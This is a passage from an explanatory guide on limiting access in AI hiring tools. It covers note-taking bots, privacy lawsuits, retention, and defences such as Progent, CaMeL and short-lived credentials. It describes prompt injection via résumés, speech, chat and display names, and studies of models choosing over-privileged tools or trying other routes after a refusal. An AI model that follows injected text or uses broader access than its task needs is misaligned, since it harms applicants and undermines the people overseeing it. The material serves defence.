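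A shared link is a weak limit on access. Some Fireflies customers can let people without an account open shared meetings, and Fireflies' *Public Meeting Access* says that these guests can read the full transcript and play the audio. Otherwise, a visitor may have to sign in, but anyone can create an account. Links can expire after 24 hours, but only if the user chooses this when sharing.

The meeting platform's settings also affect who can see recordings and notes. Microsoft warned in a January 2025 version of its Teams guidance that sharing a link to the recording overrides the organiser's choice of audience, and that the choice isn't available for meetings without a calendar entry. In Google Meet, the organiser can share notes with all guests, internal guests or only the hosts, according to Google's *Calendar & Meet settings for "take notes for me"*. An administrator can have the notes start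 automatically for certain meetings, and a link to them appears in the calendar event. Webex shares less, since internal invitees see the summary and transcript only if the host allows it.

With the separate calendar events proposed for the scheduler, a bot that takes its recipients from the interviewers' event would leave out the candidate, even if someone leaves the default in place. The firm should confirm this with a mock interview, because a bot may also collect addresses from the call itself.

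### When the wrong person reads them

In September 2024, the engineer Alex Bilzerian wrote on X that Otter had emailed him a transcript of his video meeting with a venture capital firm, which included hours of the investors' private conversation after he left. This is only his account, but it fits the product's settings. University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts* says that Otter shares transcripts by default, and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville has told its users how to make their notes private.

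Suppose the example firm's interviewers stay on the call after one interview in ten to compare impressions. If the bot keeps recording and emails its notes to everyone on the invitation, 30 candidates a month will receive those remarks.

The safest fix is for the recorder to stop when the candidate disconnects and resume only if she returns. Interviewers can then hold the debrief on a video link that the bot can't access. Asking interviewers to remember to stop the recording is less reliable, particularly at the end of a long day.

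Interview notes can also reach the wrong employees. If everyone in the workspace can open them, someone who has applied for an internal promotion can read what the interviewers thought of her and how the other candidates answered the same questions.

### Injection by speech or chat

A candidate can try to manipulate the model by speaking, because the bot turns her words into text. A spoken instruction about how to rate her works like one written in a résumé. The two résumé detectors described earlier can't help, because a transcript has no hidden text. She could also put the instruction in the meeting chat, on a shared slide if the bot takes screenshots, or in her display name, which a transcript may repeat every time she speaks.

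Interviewers would hear or see most of these attempts, which makes them riskier for the candidate than white text. But a candidate who joins early or leaves last may be alone with the bot, so the recorder should run only while at least one interviewer is present.

The closest test so far is CodeWall's attempt on Jack, the voice agent for job seekers. The attempt failed in all 28 rounds, but this is little evidence about note-taking bots, because Jack was answering requests and a note-taking bot only writes up what it hears. Attackers also usually can't see how a silent bot responded, so they can't adjust their wording.

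The default recap email removes that protection by showing her the result, and it gives the tool a way to send data out. If the summariser can search past meetings, an injected sentence could prompt it to include interviewers' remarks about other candidates, and the recap would deliver them to her inbox. A bot with these settings has all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

An employer can test its own tool in an afternoon. A colleague plays a weak candidate in a recorded mock interview, then records it again with one added sentence claiming that the firm has dropped a requirement. Such claims were usually the most effective trick in Mu and colleagues' résumé experiment. If the service accepts uploaded recordings, as Fireflies does, the firm can process each version ten times to allow for ordinary variation between runs, then compare the draft scorecards.

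### Separating the recorder from the summariser

Recording, transcribing, summarising and sharing need very different access. A note-taking service usually does all four, so its vendor may hold the audio, every past transcript, an email channel and a key to the ATS.

| Part | Reads | Writes | Can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | The sound of one call | One recording and one transcript, to storage that it can't read back | Past interviews, the ATS, email |
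| Summariser | One transcript and the scorecard's questions | One draft scorecard | Recordings, other transcripts, the ATS, email, the web |
| Ordinary code | The scorecard that an interviewer has accepted | A note in that candidate's record | Recordings and transcripts |

The recorder doesn't need to send messages, but the connection it needs to the meeting platform may let it speak or post in the chat. The firm can turn those abilities off where the platform allows it, and let the recorder connect only to the platform and the storage. A thief with the storage key could then add a false recording but couldn't open a real one. A thief who took over the recorder could still listen to live interviews, about 14 each working day.

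The summariser works from text, so it doesn't need a recording of the candidate's voice. Code should replace the speakers' names with "candidate" and "interviewer 1", which also removes anything the candidate put in their display name. The code should leave out the chat and everything after the candidate disconnects. The summariser then finds passages that answer each scorecard question, and the interviewer gives the rating.

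The interviewer was in the room, so a manipulated draft is easier to catch here than in résumé screening. She should also remove any health or family details the model copied into the draft, since the hiring manager will read it later. Visa questions and requests for adjustments fit better in a separate, unrecorded call with the recruiter.

Searching across past interviews recreates the aggregation problem. Fireflies lets users search "All Meetings" as well as their own, so each person can search every meeting the privacy settings allow them to see. A firm comparing finalists needs only their accepted scorecards.

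Few employers will build this system themselves. Those that buy one can ask the vendor whether the product can save recordings to the customer's own storage, and whether an administrator can switch off search and automatic email. Using the meeting platform's built-in notes avoids adding another supplier. However, Google saves its notes as documents, and a general office assistant with access to those documents could read the notes from every interview.

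### Lawsuits over consent and voiceprints

The lawsuits against note-taking companies are mostly about recording people without their consent and what the vendor does with the recordings. The main case against Otter began in August 2025, when Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued under federal and state wiretap law (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool*, 2025). Seven plaintiffs now allege that Otter's bot recorded them without everyone's consent and that Otter kept their recordings and voiceprints to train its models.

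MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims go ahead, including the wiretap claims and one under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers voiceprints. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but the plaintiffs may amend them. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out that the ruling does not establish that Otter broke any law.

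Otter argued that its bot was an invited participant that recorded on the host's behalf. In an earlier California case, the court accepted a similar argument from a software provider that acted only as its customer's tool. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that Otter's argument failed because Otter also used the conversations to improve its own models. The article advises companies to ask vendors whether they keep customers' conversations and reuse them for training.

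California separately requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. One plaintiff met the confidentiality requirement by describing a call with a medical professional, but two others only called their conversations "private" or "sensitive", which was too vague. A candidate who discussed her health in an interview would probably have a stronger claim than one who discussed only her work.

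Other courts may not follow the same reasoning. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* that a California federal judge dismissed claims that Google broke the state's privacy law by training AI on Home Depot's customer calls.

Two suits against Fireflies concern voiceprints. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed in Illinois that December, the plaintiff argues the feature Fireflies advertises as "Speaker Recognition" has to build a template of each person's voice. She had joined a nonprofit's online meeting and never had a Fireflies account, according to Mondaq's *AI Meeting Assistants And Biometric Privacy*. She says Fireflies collected her voiceprint without written notice or her written consent, and published no schedule for destroying such data. Top Class Actions (2026) reported a similar suit by Ethan Fricker in March. Neither case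 appears to have produced a ruling yet.

Built-in notes don't avoid the issue. *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a new suit that makes the same kind of allegation about Zoom's AI Companion.

These suits target the vendors, but Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*, says it is unclear whether companies that use such tools are immune. BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If a court found one negligent violation for each of 100 Illinois candidates, damages would total $100,000. Employers outside Illinois could face the same question, since the Otter plaintiffs only had to allege that they lived in Illinois and were there during the meetings.

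Employers may also be responsible for getting consent without realizing it. Otter's privacy policy leaves this to its customers, according to Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*. Fireflies gives advance notice only if someone turns that setting on, and Granola's notices are optional too. Saying only "this call will be recorded" may not be enough either. In a suit against the voice-AI company SoundHound, the plaintiff argues that those words didn't tell her that an outside company would use the call for its own purposes.

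The example firm should therefore tell candidates in writing which company records the interview, what it keeps and for how long. It should offer an unrecorded interview to anyone who prefers one. It should turn off speaker recognition and forbid the vendor to train on the recordings. A recorder can usually label speakers without voiceprints because each person joins through a separate connection. The labels are less precise when several interviewers share a room, but that is a small loss.

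### How long to keep recordings

The number of interviews on file equals the number recorded each month multiplied by the number of months the firm keeps them. At 300 a month, the example firm would hold 7,200 after two years, or 900 if it deleted each one after three months. The number of candidates on file is smaller because some have several interviews.

A shorter retention period reduces what a break-in at the vendor could expose, but it does much less to limit what someone could see with one interviewer's stolen login. For a stolen login, limiting access to the people involved in each interview matters more, because each of the firm's 120 interviewers takes part in only seven or eight interviews a month.

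| How someone gets in | Shared workspace, kept two years | Named people only, kept three months |
|---|---|---|
| One interviewer's login | 7,200 interviews | About 23 |
| A manipulated summariser | 7,200, if it can search past meetings | 1 |
| The recorder's storage key | 7,200, if the key can read | 0 |
| A break-in at the vendor | 7,200 | 900 |

The firm can delete audio sooner than text. If it kept audio for only a week, it would have about 70 recordings at a time. Some products, such as SuperOffice's note-taker, have a separate deletion setting for audio and video files. But deleting audio while keeping transcripts leaves most of the sensitive content in the form easiest to steal. Two years of hour-long interviews would take up about 7 terabytes as video, at the rate Nolan gives. The transcripts would take up less than 400 megabytes if people spoke about 9,000 words an hour, and a thief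 could copy them in minutes.

Deletion also misses copies that have left the system. If the bot emails a recap to the candidate and three interviewers, two years of interviews produce 28,800 emails, which the retention setting doesn't delete. Notes in the ATS and downloaded files also remain. Avoiding these copies is easier than finding them later, which is another reason to turn off the recap emails.

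Three months may be too short in some cases. If a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim, for example, the recording could help either side by showing what the interviewers asked. The firm can keep the accepted scorecards for as long as employment law requires and delete the rest on schedule. If it expects a claim, it should suspend deletion only for that candidate's interviews.

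## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt can't enforce a limit, because whether the limit holds still depends on the model's output, which is generated with the applicant's text in the context window. Enforcement needs a separate check that can block a call whatever the model proposes, although better-trained models reduce how often the check has to block one. A vendor could write most of the limits proposed for the three hiring tools into the model's instructions in minutes and without new software, for example by telling a scheduler to invite only the applicant and her interviewers, but those instructions wouldn't replace the check.

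### What an instruction changes

Models often choose more powerful tools than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the 544 scenarios mentioned in the first section. Each model got a task and six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three had broader powers than the task required. For a question about a calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broader one could also open emails and files. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see how the models reacted.

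A choice counted as over-privileged if a model used a broader tool before trying all the narrow ones. Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in under 10%. Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a broader tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

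Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One small Qwen model learned to refuse most harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving up helped, but less as errors accumulated. Retraining three small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice worked better, with little loss on general tests. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, and the best of the three reached 18.9%. Even that model made an over-privileged choice in almost one scenario in five, and few employers can retrain the model inside a vendor's product.

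In a follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out that the original measure does not count the use of a broader tool if the model has already tried each narrow one once. Every narrow tool worked on the second attempt, so the broader tool was unnecessary in those cases too. They reran the scenarios on eight models, with the same instruction and with a label rating each tool's power from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the five larger models used a broader tool at any point.

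| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Claude's rate was low partly because it often gave up. Without the instruction, it usually tried each narrow tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the use of a broader tool instead of preventing it.

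Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may choose better, but one scenario is close to hiring work. The model is asked to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal HR process, with its checks and logs, or write directly to the employee database. A firm can prevent the direct write by withholding the database tool, without knowing how often a model would choose it.

### Five levels of limit

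Withholding a tool is only one way to narrow access. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels, which apply to hiring as follows.

| Level | What the check decides | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | The summariser sees none |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | The scheduler can create an event only after the applicant has chosen a slot |
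| Argument | Which record, recipient or amount the call may name | An invitation can go only to the address in the applicant's record and to her interviewers |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | A calendar search returns busy times without titles |
| Delegation | What the agent may pass to another agent | An assistant that asks a second agent to summarise a transcript doesn't pass on its email access |

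Agent frameworks tend to provide the first level and leave out the third. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several common frameworks that let developers choose which tools an agent has but did not check each call by default. A scheduler built this way might have no tool for deleting events but still be able to invite anyone.

The set of visible tools can also change during a task. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give the example of an assistant that summarises an email and doesn't need to see the tools for sending, forwarding or deleting one. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has recorded an authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient. On their benchmark, this stopped all the injected calls to hidden tools, but the protection collapsed when injected text could forge the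 authorisation. At the example firm, the "recipient confirmed" mark would therefore have to come from a recruiter's click or the ATS's contact field, never from the model's conclusions after reading a résumé.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent system that fixes the maximum authority for a whole task before it reads any outside text. The agent's helpers can receive only a share of that authority. A recruiting assistant could work the same way, since the recruiter's request usually identifies the role and the applicant.

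According to Surapani and colleagues, a check that runs close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is harder to bypass but may only be able to identify whose key made the request. For example, a calendar service can detect that an invitation has four guests, but not which applicant the recruiter meant. The intermediate service proposed for the summariser and the scheduler runs between the model and the data and can have both pieces of information, provided that the vendor's tool has no other key to the calendar.

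### Rules checked before each call

To compare three approaches to such checks, suppose a recruiter tells a general assistant to "invite this applicant" to an interview, and the time and the three interviewers are already in the ATS. The applicant's résumé contains a hidden instruction to send a copy of the invitation to an outside address. That copy would do little harm, because the applicant could forward her own invitation. But an assistant that takes recipients from a résumé could send more than an invitation to that address.

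Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and its arguments. A call that matches no rule fails. For this request, Progent could work as follows:

1. Before the assistant reads anything, a language model turns the recruiter's request into rules. These allow the assistant to open this applicant's record.
2. The assistant opens the record, which contains the contact details, the interview plan and the résumé.
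3. The language model proposes new rules that allow an invitation to the applicant and the three interviewers.
4. A solver, a program that compares the two sets of rules by exact logic, checks whether the new set allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the new rules need approval. If they only remove permissions, they apply at once.
5. The assistant, misled by the résumé, tries to add the outside address as a guest. No rule allows that guest, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The assistant can then send the invitation without the extra guest.

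The third step is the weak point because the model writing the rules has now read the résumé, and the hidden sentence might lead it to add the outside address as well. The solver would detect that the rules had become broader, but the legitimate invitation also requires broader rules, so whoever approves the change would have to spot one wrong address among five.

Progent also supports fixed rules that the task's own rules can't override. If the invitation tool had separate fields for the applicant and for staff, someone at the firm could write a rule once that requires every address in the staff field to use the firm's domain. The tool then couldn't invite a second outsider.

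On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions in banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The rules written before the agent read anything reduced it to 2.5% on their own. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed their tasks about as well as before. They set the main test to approve every request for broader rules, to imitate a careless user, so the results don't depend on an attentive one.

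Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. An employer shouldn't expect that rate for invitations. The address is unknown until the assistant opens the record, so each invitation could need its own approval unless a fixed rule covers it.

*Progent* leaves two kinds of attack out of scope. One changes only the text a model writes, for example by making a summary flattering. The other stays within the permissions the task needs, for example by persuading the assistant to prefer one valid option over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only as good as the rules, and people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text could loosen the rules during a task, which the solver is meant to prevent.

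### Permissions derived from the task

A second approach works out which permissions a request needs and grants only those. MiniScope does this with OAuth scopes, the named permissions on most of the tokens described in the first section. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope records which scopes include others, then uses an optimiser to choose among them based on a penalty assigned to each. For the invitation, a scope for a single calendar would be better than one for every calendar the user can open.

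This would keep the assistant out of unrelated systems, but it wouldn't stop the copy. A scope for creating events doesn't limit who is invited, so the same permission covers inviting four people or five.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the optimiser's answer is unique. With Microsoft's calendar permissions, for example, a tool looking for a free hour might need access to either the meeting titles on 1,500 calendars or the full contents of three. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the result depends on how someone weighted titles against descriptions. The firm should decide how to weigh them before it adopts a tool that automates the choice.

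PAuth, from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), goes further by tying permission to a particular call. Each service involved in a task receives the user's request and determines which call the task requires. The calendar service would allow one new event whose guests' addresses come from the contact field of this applicant's record and the interview plan, without needing the actual addresses in advance. If the assistant submits an event with a guest whose address came from the résumé's text, the service refuses it. Once the event exists, no permission remains for an attacker or a later session to use.

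In principle, PAuth is the best fit for this request, but the ATS and the calendar service would both have to support it, and the request has to be clear enough. "Invite this applicant" leaves unclear whether the hiring manager should attend, so two services could interpret it differently. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a manipulated prompt might produce a broader permission than the user intended. A form in which the recruiter picks the applicant, the interviewers and the time would remove most of the ambiguity without needing a language model to interpret the request.

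### Separating the plan from the data

The third approach fixes the plan before any outside text can influence it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which one model reads only the user's request and writes a list of steps, and a separate component carries them out with access to the tool each step needs. Text in a résumé can't add a step, because the list already exists when the system opens the résumé.

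Hostile text can still change the content of a planned step. If the plan is to summarise a report and email the summary, a hostile report can put a fraudulent link in the email. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend reading untrusted text with a separate, quarantined model. The proposed scheduler uses one to reduce an applicant's reply to a slot number.

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes the plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language and adds a check on each tool call based on where its data came from. The plan for the invitation might have three lines that open the record, take the address from the contact field, and create the event with that address and the interviewers. The hidden sentence cannot add a fourth line. If the plan took the address from the résumé instead, it could pick up the outside address, but that address would be labeled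 as coming from the applicant's document. A rule that invitations may use only addresses from the contact field would then block the call.

Information-flow control, which Lahjouji and Colaco singled out for leaks between sources and between sessions, labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may see it. When a program combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A message that draws on a public job advert and an interviewer's private notes is therefore private, and a check at the email tool can refuse to send it to the applicant. To prevent leaks between sessions, the firm has to store the labels with the data, so that a saved note based on a résumé remains untrusted when another session loads it.

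FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), combines such labels with selective hiding, which can keep a résumé hidden from the planning model while still letting the plan refer to it. If the model needs to read the résumé, FIDES treats everything it decides afterwards as influenced by untrusted text, and a rule can then forbid it to invite outsiders. The paper reports that, on AgentDojo, FIDES securely completed a wide range of tasks with "a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected agents.

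The labels cover only data that a program copies or combines, so they don't prevent every leak. For example, an applicant who is rejected an hour after a reference call can guess what the referee said, even though she has received no confidential text.

| Approach | What stops the copy to the outside address | How it could still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | No rule allows that guest | The rules change after the résumé is read, and somebody approves them |
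| MiniScope | Nothing, because the scope doesn't name guests | The assistant adds the guest |
| PAuth | The call doesn't match the one the calendar service expects | The service misinterprets the request |
| CaMeL and FIDES | The address has the wrong origin | The firm's rule accepts addresses from résumés |

The benchmark results are encouraging but don't establish how well these systems would work in recruiting. AgentDojo's office tasks include email and calendars, but not an ATS with 60,000 strangers' documents. Progent's main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model, so the 39.9% attack success rate without protection is a poor guide to current models. An attacker who knows a firm's rules could design an attack around the actions they permit. That risk is smaller than with filters, because a rule about recipients applies however the attacker words the résumé.

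### Credentials that last for one task

All three approaches control what the assistant can do through its tools, so none of them stops someone who steals the key and calls the ATS directly. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the firm needs credentials that grant little access and expire soon.

GitHub offers such credentials for code. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App can issue tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories. If the ATS could issue similar tokens for records, the example firm's summariser would receive a token for one job application and lose it after writing the summary. Where the ATS can't, the intermediate service holds the broad key and issues its own short-lived tokens to the tools.

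If the scheduler gets a new five-minute token for each of the 300 interviews it books a month, a valid token would exist for at most 25 hours a month, about 3.5% of the time, and each would allow one booking. Expiry also helps with broader tokens. In the earlier example of a stolen key that works for 24 hours, a one-hour token would cut the largest loss from 12,000 records to 500.

That holds only if the thief can't get a new token. Hostile code inside the tool, like the code planted in LiteLLM, could keep requesting tokens for as long as it ran. Limiting the number of uses helps, and *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool tokens that expire after a set time or number of calls. The issuing service should also check that a real task is waiting, so that a scheduler can't get a token when no recruiter has moved anyone to the interview stage.

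The tool also needs a way to prove its identity before it receives its first token. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate login that only identifies the program and gives no access to data. Each tool should have its own login. If the summariser and the scheduler share an account, the log can't show which one opened a record, and the firm can't shut one down without stopping the other.

For each call, the log should record the tool, the recruiter whose request led to it, the record or recipient, the rule that allowed or refused it, and the result. The log should refer to applicants by record number and leave out résumé text, or it will become another copy of the database. The tools shouldn't be able to edit the log.

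Surapani and colleagues also distinguish between suspending, retiring and deleting an identity. An administrator who sees a tool opening records at 3 a.m. can suspend it at once and keep the history investigators need. A leaked credential, a change of model or a new feature should also prompt a review. A note-taking bot that gains an email feature in an update has more access than the firm approved, even if nobody changed its settings.

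Revocation takes time to work. Some services keep accepting a revoked token because they hold a temporary copy of it, and requests already under way may finish. Parkinson and colleagues say a working system would need to measure that delay. The Friday-evening drill described in "How to measure blast radius" would do so.

Checking each call doesn't remove the need to withdraw old permissions. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between whether a permission is right for each call and whether it lasts longer than it should. A scheduler might use an interviewer's calendar properly in March and still have access in June, after the role has closed. The firm can avoid this by tying each permission to a role and withdrawing it when the ATS marks the role as closed.

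### Writes that need a person

Some actions remain risky even with the right recipient and a fresh token. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The code first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The example firm's list might look like this.

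| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Save a draft summary for one applicant | Allow |
| Book an agreed slot with a fixed message | Allow |
| Add a summary to the ATS | Ask a recruiter |
| Email text that a model wrote | Ask a recruiter |
| Add an outside guest who isn't the applicant | Ask a recruiter |
| Reject an applicant, delete notes, export records or share a calendar | Refuse |

Sending people fewer actions to approve matters because they approve too many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions as they came up accepted 96 of the 238 requests (40.3%) that went beyond what the user had asked for. This is better evidence than the 93% approval rate for one coding agent, since most of that agent's requests may have been reasonable.

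Rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live approval in the study's first sample of 94 people. Only 16 of them were in the group that wrote rules, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. That group was later enlarged, and in the full study its members approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that their rules left for them to decide, possibly because the rules had already settled the easier cases. Either way, a firm shouldn't ask 40 recruiters to write their own permission rules when one security team can write and test a single set.

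*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why people stop reviewing what an agent does. It examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work on users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that a tool shouldn't stop asking for permission just because a user repeatedly clicks "allow", since those clicks may reflect fatigue or deadlines.

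Firms can reduce the number of approval prompts by asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, one of the current options listed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A recruiter could approve "invite these six applicants, with these interviewers, this week" once, and code would hold the assistant to that plan. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it adds to the tool's standing access, which users may not notice.

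The approver also needs enough information to know when to refuse. The same paper found that most approval prompts in current products show only a command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, ranging from a bare request to one that links the action to earlier events and states their combined consequence. The most detailed screen would suit hiring, where each step can look harmless on its own. For example, a prompt to invite a guest looks routine unless it also shows that the assistant has just opened 30 other applicants' records.

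For the invitation, the screen should show the full guest list, the exact text, the source of each address and whether the recruiter can undo the action. It would label the outside address "found in the résumé, not in the applicant's contact details". Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts the issuing system holds, because an injected instruction may control the assistant's own account of what it is doing. The recruiter should be able to remove one guest and approve the rest, so that refusing the copy doesn't cancel the interview.

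A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If a recruiter refuses the outside guest, code should block that address for the rest of the task, including in emails and calendar descriptions.

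### When the limits get in the way

Tight limits can stop legitimate work, and software that infers them will sometimes get them wrong. In the evaluation of task-based permissions described earlier, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. If that rate applied to the example firm's 300 interviews, a person would have to finish 63 bookings a month, which would take a little over five hours at five minutes each. A firm could manage that, but recruiters who are refused access every day may ask for the old, broad key back.

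In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose limits that can stretch. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each loan expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example. While it lasts, it draws on a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is:

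cost = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 to read, 3 to write, 9 to administer), and h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how many parts of a forbidden combination the session already has. If the forbidden combination is all three properties in the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget remains. If a request is within the maximum but exceeds the remaining budget, the owner decides.

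Once a recruiting assistant has read a résumé, borrowing access to one private record would use 3 units of its budget a minute. In the paper's simulated attack, a prompt-injected coding agent borrowed access to private code repositories one at a time, and the rising drain on its budget stopped it at eight. If each loan covered one applicant's record, the same settings would stop a manipulated assistant at about eight applicants. If the smallest loan were a key to the whole ATS, the first loan would expose all 60,000 applicants' records. Flexible limits therefore still depend on narrow permissions underneath, which an ATS may not offer without an intermediate service.

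Refusing the third property can also block legitimate requests. An assistant that has read a résumé and private calendars couldn't send the invitation in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either an owner's approval for that one use or a trusted step that cleans the data and passes it to a separate session. The narrower scheduler already has such a step, so it can book without approval.

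The proposal is a design, illustrated by a simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible. It suggests testing four versions: no information, an instruction, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. The follow-up study on the 544 scenarios has since tested the first three and concluded that visible labels can supplement enforcement but not replace it. Nobody appears to have tested the enforced budget, the part that would limit a manipulated model.

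Employers can avoid much of this difficulty with ordinary hiring tools, which repeat a few tasks, so people can write the limits in advance. The example firm could run its rules for a month without blocking anything, log each call they would have refused, and ask a coordinator which of those calls were legitimate. If the scheduler often needed a reserve interviewer's busy times, the firm could allow access to them for that role. Elastic least privilege includes a similar review of recurring requests and warns that individually sensible additions can build up into broad access. The firm should therefore remove permissions that no tool has used since the last review.
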